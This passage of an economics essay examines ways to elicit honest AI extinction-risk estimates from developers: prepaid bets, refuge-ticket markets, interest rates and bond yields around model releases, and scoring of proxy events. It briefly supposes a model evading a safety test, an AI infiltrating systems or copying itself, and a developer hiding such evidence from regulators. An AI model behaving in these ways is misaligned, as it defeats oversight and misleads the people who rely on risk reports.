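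Analysts who dislike risk will report a lower probability under the prepaid rule. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example with the ordinary quadratic rule, in which an honest report might pay as little as 43.75 while a report of 50% always pays 75, so a cautious analyst reports 50%. Under the prepaid rule, only a report of 0% carries no risk, because it creates no debt. A regulator can't assume that the effects of caution and impatience will cancel out.

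### Spending the money in time

An advance benefits the reporter in a catastrophe only if she has spent it by then. If she saves it for the repayment, she will die with it unspent. A commenter on Grilo's post claimed that such a bet can't benefit the pessimist unless she plans to spend all her money before the repayment is due.

Suppose she can spend a share *f* of the advance before the catastrophe, and the rest keeps its full value if humanity survives. She then faces the same problem as a reporter who is paid afterwards, when money has kept a share *f* of its worth, so the earlier formula applies with *f* in place of *w*. If she puts the chance of extinction at 10% and can spend only half the advance in time, she should report 5.3%.

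Payment in advance therefore raises *w* from zero to the share of the money that the reporter can enjoy before the end. That share may be small if the catastrophe comes suddenly or she already has more money than she can use. An advance of $190,000 would probably not change the spending of a large AI developer with billions in the bank.

Caplan says he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks anyone who took the view seriously would do so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is certain of the date. But someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is 50% likely also sees an even chance of spending the 2030s in debt, and a holiday now may not justify the risk of bankruptcy. If she doesn't borrow, that is weak evidence that she doesn't believe what she says.

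### Getting the money back

The optimist, by contrast, worries that a pessimist who spends everything may be unable to repay him. In a discussion called *Betting on bad futures*, one commenter concluded that nobody who understood this risk would lend her the money. Others answered that she could work to pay off the debt, or pledge a house as collateral and go on living in it.

The economist Garett Jones proposed "uninsurance policies" on Econlib (2012). The pessimist collects the premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones thought the main obstacle was whether she could be trusted to pay. He suggested that, for $1 now, she promise $2 in twelve years if she could offer collateral and perhaps $4 if she couldn't. If those sums are in constant dollars, the first contract benefits her only when she thinks extinction is more than 37% likely, and the second only when she thinks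 it is more than 68% likely.

Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised transfer to match what he could have earned on shares, and he expected to receive 90%. In March 2025, Bruce, a forum user, tried to make repayment more secure with a deed of gift. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised him $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Bruce thought that the difficulty of legal enforcement was holding back such agreements, and he shared a template, though he warned that it was no guarantee. Colbourn owes each instalment only if more than a billion people are alive at the time, so a catastrophe that killed seven billion and left a billion survivors would also release him.

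The chance of default affects the scoring rule in the same way as interest. Suppose a reporter believes the chance of extinction is 1%, and also expects a 10% chance of escaping repayment if humanity survives. Her best report is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or 10.9%. If she never intends to repay, her best report is 100%, because that gets her the largest advance.

A regulator could prevent most defaults by taking a deposit. Suppose every developer deposits $1 million. A developer that reports 0% gets it all back at the horizon. One that reports 10% gets $190,000 back immediately and $800,000 at the horizon, so it gives up $10,000 to get some of its money early. The deposit covers the whole repayment for any report up to 50%. But the developer is now only choosing how much of its own money to leave locked up, and how much it values getting money early depends on how badly it needs cash.

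### Paying companies to declare danger

For small probabilities, the rule gives as little reason to be honest as the ordinary Brier score does. A company that reports its true estimate, *p*, instead of zero gains only *p*² of the stake (the largest sum the regulator would advance). If its estimate is 1% and the stake is $1 million, it gains $100. To make honesty worth $1 million to that company, the regulator would need a stake of $10 billion and would have to advance $199 million.

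The logarithmic rule helps less here than on ordinary questions because it requires a much larger advance. If the lowest permitted report is 0.01%, an honest company expects to gain about $7,900 for every $1 million the regulator advances, compared with about $5,000 under the Brier version. Both sums are trivial compared with the cost of losing a licence. Under the Brier version, lost sales also lower the company's most profitable report by as much as they did for an ordinary event scored afterwards.

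Large stakes would also create a political problem. With $1 million at stake, a company that reported a 10% risk would receive $190,000 and one that reported 50% would receive $750,000. The regulator would lend the most money to whichever company said its product was most likely to kill everyone, and the company could spend the money on building that product. This would be hard to explain to taxpayers, even if the mathematics were sound. The deposit scheme uses no public money, but the company that declares the most danger still gets the largest early refund.

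### Betting on protective policies

Simon Lermen argued in 2026 that prepaid bets make little sense for either side. If the catastrophe happens, the pessimist has had only a short and mostly useless period to spend the money. The optimist has no reason to expect her to save any of it. If she does save it, along with enough to cover a doubled repayment, she leaves twice the original sum unspent until the catastrophe.

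One reply suggested giving the pessimist a year after the settlement date to raise the money. She could then spend everything before that date and earn it back if she turned out to be wrong, but the optimist would still have to trust her to find work and pay.

Lermen proposed that pessimists bet on protective policies instead, such as a federal moratorium on data centres or an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China. If a pessimist bets that a moratorium will pass and it does, she collects money and expects to live longer. If it fails, she loses money that she expected to have less time to spend. Anyone who doubts that the moratorium will pass can take the other side, even if they agree with her about extinction.

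Suppose a forecaster thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing. She puts humanity's chance of survival at 90% if it passes and 45% if it doesn't, and she cares about money only if she survives. She will bet at her true odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 2, the ratio of the two survival chances, which gives 1 to 2. She will therefore pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes, although she thinks it only 20% likely to pass.

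An observer who saw her pay 33 cents would not know whether she feared extinction or expected the moratorium to pass. Even if he knew she gave the moratorium a 20% chance of passing, he could infer only that she thought it would double the chance of survival. She would pay the same price if she thought it would raise that chance from 10% to 20%. The bet can show how much she thinks a policy would help, which is useful to a legislator, but it doesn't show how likely she thinks extinction is, which a risk report is supposed to state.

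One commenter replied to Lermen that money might be worth little if excellent policies passed, since the danger would be over, or if none came close, since everyone would be doomed. It would be worth most in between, so a pessimist who wanted money to reduce the risk might not know which side to take. Lermen answered that he meant money for personal spending. Others noted that the pessimist's bet would tie up funds she could have used to campaign for the moratorium, and would reward her opponents for blocking it. It would also push the market price away from the policy's real chance of passing, which other people use the price to estimate.

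### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson proposes replacing money with something that would be useful in the disaster. In *Refuge Markets* he imagines a refuge in a mine, stocked with years of food and power and continuously occupied by forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. The organisers would auction tickets for the amateur places years ahead, and people could trade them. A ticket would keep its value until very near the end, so nobody would have to settle a bet after the catastrophe.

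The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates, on how rich people were and on how willing they were to live in a mine. In a later version, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore proposes a cheap hotel beside each refuge, with equally plain living conditions but little protection. The number of hotel tickets that people will trade for one refuge ticket indicates the danger. He mentions a $2 million shelter that could support 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Somebody would have to subsidise the scheme to get the information.

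Ignoring everything except safety, a refuge ticket should cost more than a hotel ticket by

chance of a disaster during the stay × increase in the holder's chance of surviving it × what the holder would pay to survive

Suppose a stay at the hotel is worth $1,000 to a buyer who would pay $5 million to survive. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% and the refuge raises her chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points, a refuge ticket is worth $1,000 more than a hotel ticket, or twice as much. The price would be the same if the disaster were five times less likely and the refuge were certain to save her. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly objected that a ticket's price reflects many things besides the end of the world, and so gives a biased estimate of its probability.

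The more promising use of Hanson's tickets is to compare policies. The organisers could sell some tickets valid only if a government had started a geoengineering programme by a certain date, and others valid only if it hadn't. If refuge tickets were worth fewer hotel tickets with the programme than without it, that would indicate that traders thought the programme made disaster less likely. Errors that affected both prices equally would cancel out. Hanson argues that, similarly, the risk of the refuge's managers turning ticket holders away would distort the comparison only if traders thought one policy made this more likely. Another commenter expected those in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as a crisis began.

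*Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that ticket holders must have time to reach the shelter, so the tickets can't cover a catastrophe that strikes without warning. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* is more hopeful about the tickets but doubts that a market would do much to correct people's irrational beliefs about such risks. Even with perfectly rational traders, the comparison would leave out any catastrophe that was as likely to kill the people in the mine as the people in the hotel.

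## What interest rates and asset prices reveal about expected extinction

A prepaid bet on extinction works like a loan, so ordinary lending and borrowing can reflect expectations of extinction even when people don't think of them as bets. If many people expected humanity to die out, they would have less reason to save, because nobody would be left to spend the savings, and more reason to borrow. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, the real interest rate would rise. A regulator could then look for signs of these expectations in government bond prices. This measure wouldn't depend on reports that companies could shade, and no single developer could easily move so large a market.

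Interest rates also respond to many other things, though, and economists disagree about how to separate them.

### How fear of the end raises the rate

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend some money for a year. A dollar next year is worth less to her than a dollar today, partly because she is impatient and partly because she and everyone else may be dead by then. If her income is growing, she will also be richer next year and need the extra dollar less. She will lend only if the interest makes up for all of this. Let *ρ* be her impatience, *h* the hazard rate of extinction, *g* the growth of her consumption and *γ* her aversion to uneven consumption, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as she gets richer. She breaks even at an interest rate *i* for which

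1 + *i* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*γ* / (1 − *h*)

When all the numbers are small, this is very nearly a sum:

real interest rate = impatience + extinction hazard + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

Without the hazard, this is the Ramsey rule. The table uses an aversion of 1, which means that a person who becomes 2% richer values an extra dollar about 2% less.

| What people expect | Impatience | Extinction hazard | Growth | Real interest rate |
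|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Doom | 1% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Boom | 1% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

Two percentage points of annual extinction risk raise the interest rate exactly as much as two points of extra growth. Over thirty years, that risk gives humanity a 45% chance of dying out, while the extra growth makes people 80% richer. Someone who saw only the 4% rate could not tell whether lenders expected the added risk or the added growth.

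The formula also assumes that money is worth nothing after the catastrophe. If a bond still pays out and a dollar is then worth *w* times as much as before, the hazard raises the rate by *h* × (1 − *w*) rather than *h*. When *w* is above 1, as it can be after a survivable catastrophe, the hazard lowers the rate. Suppose lenders fear a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and a 0.9% yearly chance of a survivable catastrophe. If a dollar is worth 11% more after the survivable catastrophe, the two effects cancel, and the rate is the same as if lenders feared neither.

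### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

The Cold War provides some evidence that people save less when they fear the world will end. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, compared private saving in the United States with the Doomsday Clock, which a group of atomic scientists sets closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown. Americans saved much less when the clock was closer to midnight, though Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. Many other things also changed between 1945 and 1980.

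In a second test, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod 1988) compared private saving rates in twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Gallup had asked people in each country how likely they thought a world war was within ten years. In the United States, 54.5% of those with an opinion put the chance at one half or more, and the saving rate was 9.6%. In Greece, only 18.2% did, and the saving rate was 18.9%. After allowing for age, income growth, pensions and how many older men still worked, Slemrod found that the saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people this worried was ten percentage points higher. The published version (Slemrod 1990) covers nineteen countries and gives the same estimate.

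That estimate is too large to be explained by the worried people's saving alone. The average saving rate in the sample was about 15%. If a tenth of the population became worried and everyone else saved as before, the worried people would have to go from saving 15% of their income to spending 26% more than their income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points. Fear of war was probably correlated with some other difference between the countries that affected saving. The estimate also gives larger countries more weight. When Slemrod weighted every country equally, it fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

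Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used 1990 telephone surveys of Americans and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after adjusting for demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence.

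Studies of individual life expectancy provide better evidence of cause and effect. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A person who expects only her own early death may still save for her children, so expecting human extinction should reduce saving even more.

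None of these studies measured interest rates. Many of the people Gallup questioned may also have expected to survive a nuclear war, which would have given some of them a reason to save more.

### Whether bond investors expect transformative AI

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) collect the studies of life expectancy and apply the same reasoning to AI. (Their draft reverses the sign of most of the nuclear results, linking fear of war to more saving.) They consider two extreme outcomes: AI does what people want and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, or AI doesn't do what people want and kills everyone. Either prospect should raise real interest rates. With impatience at 1% and an aversion of 1, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%.

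They also tested whether interest rates follow expected growth, using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth estimates by one percentage point, ten-year real rates typically rose by about half a point, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so most of the movement in rates comes from the formula's other terms or from factors outside it. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. The regressions cover only growth, so the case that rates also reflect expected extinction depends on the theory and on the studies of saving.

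When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a January 2023 forum post, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than thirty years away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. On 31 March 2026, Halperin put the rate at 2.75% in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations of people in San Francisco.

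Halperin conceded that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% rather than 2% or 3%. Extinction raises the same problem. The table shows how much some of the forecasts already discussed would add to the real rate if every investor believed them and the risk were spread evenly over the period.

| Forecast | Addition to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
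| 0.38% by 2100 (median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament) | 0.005 percentage points |
| 3% by 2100 (median AI expert in the same tournament) | 0.04 points |
| 10% within ten years (roughly Evan Hubinger's figure) | 1.1 points |
| 20% within one year (Paul Christiano's figure, which includes fates other than death) | 25 points |

Bond investors plainly don't share Christiano's fear, since it would imply a one-year rate above 25%, which would be impossible to miss. The experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of eight, but their forecasts imply rates less than 0.04 percentage points apart. Nobody could find so small a difference in the 30-year rate, which rose by more than a percentage point between the end of 2022 and the spring of 2026.

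Working backwards from the 2.75% gives very different extinction risks depending on the assumptions. If impatience is 1% and expected growth accounts for 1.75%, the implied risk is zero. If growth accounts for only 1%, the remaining 0.75% implies a 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. If impatience is also only 0.5%, that chance rises to 31%. Nobody can observe impatience directly, and economists disagree about its value by well over half a point.

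Uncertainty about growth makes this worse, because people who don't know how rich they will be save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. In the version of the model that Chow and colleagues use to show this, with an aversion of 1, the rate falls by half the variance of growth. If growth had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate would fall by two points, enough to hide the entire hazard in the earlier example. Growth in ordinary economies varies far less than that, but AI might make it this uncertain.

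The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the Ramsey rule implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI creates valuable new products, people may value extra money in the future as much as they do now, however rich they become. Chow and colleagues accept that growth would then leave interest rates unchanged. The same would be true if people cared only about their wealth relative to their neighbours' and everyone got richer together. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise rates, so a sharp rise would be easier to interpret as fear of extinction. But a regulator would first have to know that one of these unusual cases was true.

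Investors might also be wrong. Someone who thinks extinction is near can bet that bond prices will fall, but she profits only if other investors come to share her fear while she still has time to spend the money.

### Why relative prices leave extinction out

Andrews and Farboodi prove that comparing the prices of assets that pay out on the same date cannot reveal how likely investors think extinction is. A regulator who can't interpret the level of interest rates therefore can't rely on such comparisons instead, although they often work for ordinary risks. For example, if shares in coastal hotels fall while shares in mountain hotels hold steady, investors may be worried about a danger from the sea.

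Let *M* be what a dollar's worth of goods on some future date is worth to investors today. It depends on how things turn out. If people are rich by then, *M* is low, and if they are poor, it is high. After extinction it is zero. Andrews and Farboodi point out that it would also be zero if AI made everything so plentiful that nobody wanted money. An asset that pays *Y* on that date has a price today equal to the average of *M* × *Y* over all possible outcomes. The outcomes in which *M* is zero add nothing, so if *s* is the probability that *M* is above zero,

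price = *s* × (average of *M* × *Y* in the outcomes where *M* is above zero)

Every asset that pays on that date has the same *s*. Dividing one asset's price by another's cancels *s*, so the ratio depends only on what investors expect in worlds where money still matters.

Suppose a bond that will pay $1 in twenty years costs 60 cents, and a riskier asset that pays on the same day costs 48 cents. Investors then learn of a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by that day, and nothing else about the future changes. The bond falls to 54 cents and the riskier asset to 43.2 cents, so the riskier asset still costs 80% as much as the bond. The interest rate on the bond rises from 2.6% a year to 3.1%. Extinction risk can therefore show up in the level of interest rates but not in the relative prices of assets that pay on the same day.

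The example assumes that extinction is equally likely whatever else happens. If extinction is more likely in prosperous futures, the riskier asset's price may fall more than the bond's. Fear of extinction distorted the price of the James Bond contract in a similar way.

Share prices are no easier to interpret than bond prices. Chow and colleagues argue that a boom would raise companies' future profits but also the interest rate investors use to discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. The company that profits may also not be publicly traded, or a government may seize its technology.

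### What bond yields did when new models came out

Even if nobody can interpret the level of interest rates, a sudden change on the right day might be informative. Andrews and Farboodi looked at American government bonds around the dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. They found 30 such dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. If investors feared that better AI would kill them, or hoped that it would make them rich, yields should have risen when a model turned out better than expected. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and keeps it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises.)

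Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They began to fall before the models were released, possibly because outside experts had early access to some of them.

Plenty of other news moves bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi asked how often a fall like this would happen by chance. They picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields changed around them. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this extreme if the releases had no effect. They also divided the releases into two groups by how Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system changed around each release. The forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13.

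| Releases | p-value, 15 trading days either side | p-value, 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 dates when forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 dates when forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

These figures include a correction for having tested many bonds at once. For all the releases together, the result is significant at the usual 0.05 level in the shorter window but not in the longer one. A second test, which allows for one company's release prompting another's, gives weaker figures of 0.080 and 0.150. The evidence is much stronger for the releases that seemed to bring AI closer. But 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and the study has less independent evidence than 30 separate windows would provide.

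Andrews and Farboodi then tested whether a change in expected extinction risk could fully explain the change in yields. The United States sells ordinary Treasury bonds, which pay a fixed number of dollars, and inflation-protected ones (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. Extinction would make both worthless. If investors had changed only their beliefs about extinction or limitless plenty, the price of a Treasury divided by the price of a TIPS of the same maturity would have stayed the same. Instead the ratio rose for longer bonds, and the rise was at least marginally significant for maturities of nine years or more. Those beliefs alone therefore probably don't explain the change in yields. The rise in the ratio suggests that investors expected lower inflation in the long run. The test doesn't show whether their fear of extinction changed as well.

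If the releases changed the chance investors put on an extreme outcome, they apparently lowered it. In a simple version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, with an aversion of 2, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by 2. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. That is hard to believe because, unless other news raised the chance again between releases, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, when the entire 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

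Interest rates have risen since 2020. Many estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have gone up by about one percentage point. A growing belief in a 10% chance of extinction per decade would have roughly that effect. To test whether AI news could explain the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in four daily estimates over three-day windows around AI releases. They found that the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in those windows. They attribute about a fifth of the rise to news about government budgets and none to Federal Reserve meetings, and they call the rise a puzzle.

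Fear could have spread gradually between releases, which a study of three-day windows would miss. High borrowing costs also have simpler possible explanations. In 2026 a Reuters columnist attributed them to an oil shock, hopes for productivity and investment in AI, which Goldman Sachs estimated at $7.6 trillion over five years. Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates whether or not anyone expects AI to be dangerous.

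### Other reasons for yields to fall on good AI news

Economists have proposed several explanations for the falling yields that don't require any change in the fear of extinction. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone gains from growth. AI raises the value of shares, which makes people who own many shares richer. People who live mainly on wages may expect to get poorer, so they put more money into safe bonds. In the model's main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, so a regulator who used the Ramsey rule to infer growth from that rate would conclude that growth had stopped. The extra return that investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

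Ricardo Caballero's explanation also starts from inequality but doesn't require anyone to get poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth than poor ones. If an AI boom makes rich households richer, they save more, which pushes interest rates down. Andrews and Farboodi note that this explanation is compatible with nearly everyone expecting to consume more.

In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while much of public spending doesn't. Official American estimates imply that if productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points less each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. The economists calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth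 would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though a note at the end of the article puts the fall at 101. Around the release of 17 AI models, the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and 9 over fifteen. On their figures, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about a hundredth of a percentage point to explain these falls.

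Andrews and Farboodi tested this idea with the price of insurance against a US government default. The price should fall if the debt becomes safer, but they found no clear pattern. This is only slight evidence against Kung and his co-authors, because they expect most of the effect to come through lower inflation and a smaller reward for the risk of holding long bonds, and the price of default insurance might not reflect either.

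Which models a study includes also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, which anyone can download and modify. Earlier work had included almost none. The study covered 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all 47 models, the effect was about zero.

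Someone worried about extinction could see support in this. If downloadable models are more dangerous because nobody can recall them or restore safeguards that users have removed, their release should raise the risk of extinction and therefore interest rates. But an open model may also spread the gains from AI more widely, or lead thousands of companies to borrow for computers of their own, and either would raise rates without any added fear of extinction. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The tests also showed no clear difference between releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier and those that moved them later, which conflicts with the most striking result in Andrews and Farboodi. Andrews and Farboodi's sample now runs several months longer, but neither study has enough releases to settle the question.

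Under the explanations based on inequality or government finances, the hazard term still affects yields. If good news about AI lowered yields by 20 basis points through the savings of the rich and raised them by 10 through fear of extinction, an economist would see a net fall of 10 and might conclude that investors did not fear extinction.

### Checking one developer's report against the market

Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% chance that its systems will cause extinction within ten years, while its staff privately believe the chance is 1%. If investors knew everything the staff know and agreed with them, the ten-year real rate would be about 9 basis points higher than the reported risk would imply. Yields moved by roughly that much around the average model release. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 dates and considerable statistical analysis to distinguish that movement from chance, whereas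 a regulator checking the developer's report would have only one date.

Investors would not know what a developer's staff know. A developer that has seen its model evade a safety test can leave that out of its report, and bond prices will not reflect it until someone leaks it. If investors take their estimate of the danger from the report, interest rates may match the developer's estimate only because investors believed it. That match would give a regulator no independent evidence that the estimate is right.

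Interest rates also combine the risk of extinction from every developer with the risk from engineered diseases and all other causes. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, well-informed investors would add about half a percentage point to the rate, but a regulator couldn't tell from the rate which of the five had filed a false report. The regulator could still use it to check whether investors share an extreme view of the risk to the world as a whole, such as Christiano's 20%. But the rate reflects only what investors believe, and they may have thought about the question much less than he has.

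The developer's share price concerns a single company, but to learn anything specific to that company, the regulator would have to compare its shares with other assets, and that comparison would not reveal a risk of extinction. If investors discovered that the developer's next system had a 5% chance of killing everyone on the day of its release, the part of every company's value that depended on later profits would fall by 5%. The developer's shares might fall further if investors thought the regulator would now block the release, but the size of that extra fall would depend on how strict they expected the regulator to be.

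## Scoring smaller events that will resolve

A regulator can't learn from market prices what one developer knows about its own systems, but it can ask that developer to forecast proxy events. These are smaller or earlier events that people treat as evidence about the catastrophe and whose outcomes will be known within a few years. An ordinary scoring rule works for these forecasts because the regulator and the developer will both still exist when payment is due.

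The incentive to report honestly is also stronger for a proxy than for a rare catastrophe. Suppose a developer believes a proxy event is 20% likely, and the regulator pays $1 million multiplied by one minus the Brier score. Reporting 0% would lower the developer's expected payment by $40,000, compared with $100 for an event it believes is 1% likely.

### Early steps, smaller disasters and near misses

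Some proxies are early steps towards a possible catastrophe. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that, in some quarter by the end of 2033, real US output per person would be at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. They staked $60,000 against $240,000, odds that imply a 20% chance. The terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), exclude rebounds from recessions and specify the official statistics that will settle the bet. Growth that fast would suggest AI had become extremely capable, but it could lead to a lasting boom as easily as to a disaster.

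A proxy can also be a smaller disaster of the same sort. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. In the 2022 extinction tournament, however, superforecasters gave a lower probability of extinction than experts did. The two panels differed, but people who think a small disaster is more likely don't necessarily think a large one is. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that accidents causing mass deaths provide no evidence about losing control of a superintelligent AI.

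In a near miss, the danger appears but something stops it before it does serious harm. For example, a developer might have to spend more than $5 million shutting down an AI that had begun to infiltrate important systems or copy itself. A near miss like this resembles a loss of control more than a factory accident does, though people may take it as proof that the safeguards work.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and clearly often have a doubtful connection to extinction. A useful proxy event must be reasonably likely and must change people's estimates of extinction risk if it happens. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fear of nuclear extinction, but they suggest its probability is below 0.001%. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are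 far more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change anyone's estimate.

### The part of the estimate that nobody scores

A reporter can calculate the probability of catastrophe from a proxy as follows:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | proxy) × P(proxy) + P(catastrophe | no proxy) × P(no proxy)

The vertical bar means "given". The scoring rule applies only to P(proxy), which also determines P(no proxy). Suppose a developer reports P(proxy) honestly but understates the two conditional probabilities.

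| Probability | What the developer believes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy happens | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, if the proxy happens | 10% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.5% | 0% |
| Catastrophe overall | 2.4% | 0.02% |

The reported risk is 120 times too low, and the developer loses nothing, because its score depends only on the 20%.

Promising to score the 10% as well if the proxy happens wouldn't help, because that payment would depend on whether extinction followed, and the developer's best report would again be zero. Adding more steps, by scoring the probability of a second event given the first and of a third given the second, doesn't solve this either. The last step always ends in extinction, and the developer can put all of its understatement into the probability for that step.

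The dishonest developer's reaction to the proxy wouldn't reveal its dishonesty either. If the proxy happened, an honest developer would raise its estimate about fourfold, from 2.4% to 10%, while the dishonest one would raise its estimate fivefold, from 0.02% to 0.1%, and so would seem at least as alarmed.

Reporting its honest forecast of 20% for the proxy is the developer's best choice only if it is paid promptly. If it had to wait until the catastrophe's horizon, it would have a 90% chance of surviving to collect if the proxy happened and a 99.5% chance if it didn't, so its best report would be 18.4%.

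People who sincerely disagree about extinction also tend to disagree about the unscored part of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Yet their median probabilities that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by the same date were 88% and 90%. Scoring them on that early step would give them almost the same score, although their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170.

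The unscored probabilities can still be useful to an official. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers then found that existing models had already reached that level on the test, which the median expert had not expected until after 2030. The experts were wrong about the timing, but their conditional estimates gave officials reason to worry more. Humanity would survive an epidemic of that size, so somebody could eventually check the 1.5% against events.

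### Finding proxies that matter

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for proxies that would change people's estimates of extinction. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, named events that would change it, and gave their new probability if each event happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers, with a branch for each way the events could turn out. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact terms. Eight superforecasters judged all of them quickly and then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist.

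The study measured how much learning the answer to each question would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction on average, which equals the improvement in her expected logarithmic score. In the example above, a forecaster who honestly reports 2.4% expects a score of −0.113. If she first learned whether the proxy had happened, and then reported 10% or 0.5% accordingly, she would expect −0.090. That would take her about 20% of the way to a perfect score of zero.

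None of the real questions came close to that for the superforecasters. The best one removed 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. It asked whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. The best of ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold removed only 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

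A few strong opinions had a large effect on these averages. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. It removed 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, but 25% for one of them. This forecaster thought the event only 0.5% likely, but would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this forecaster, the average would have been about 0.5%.

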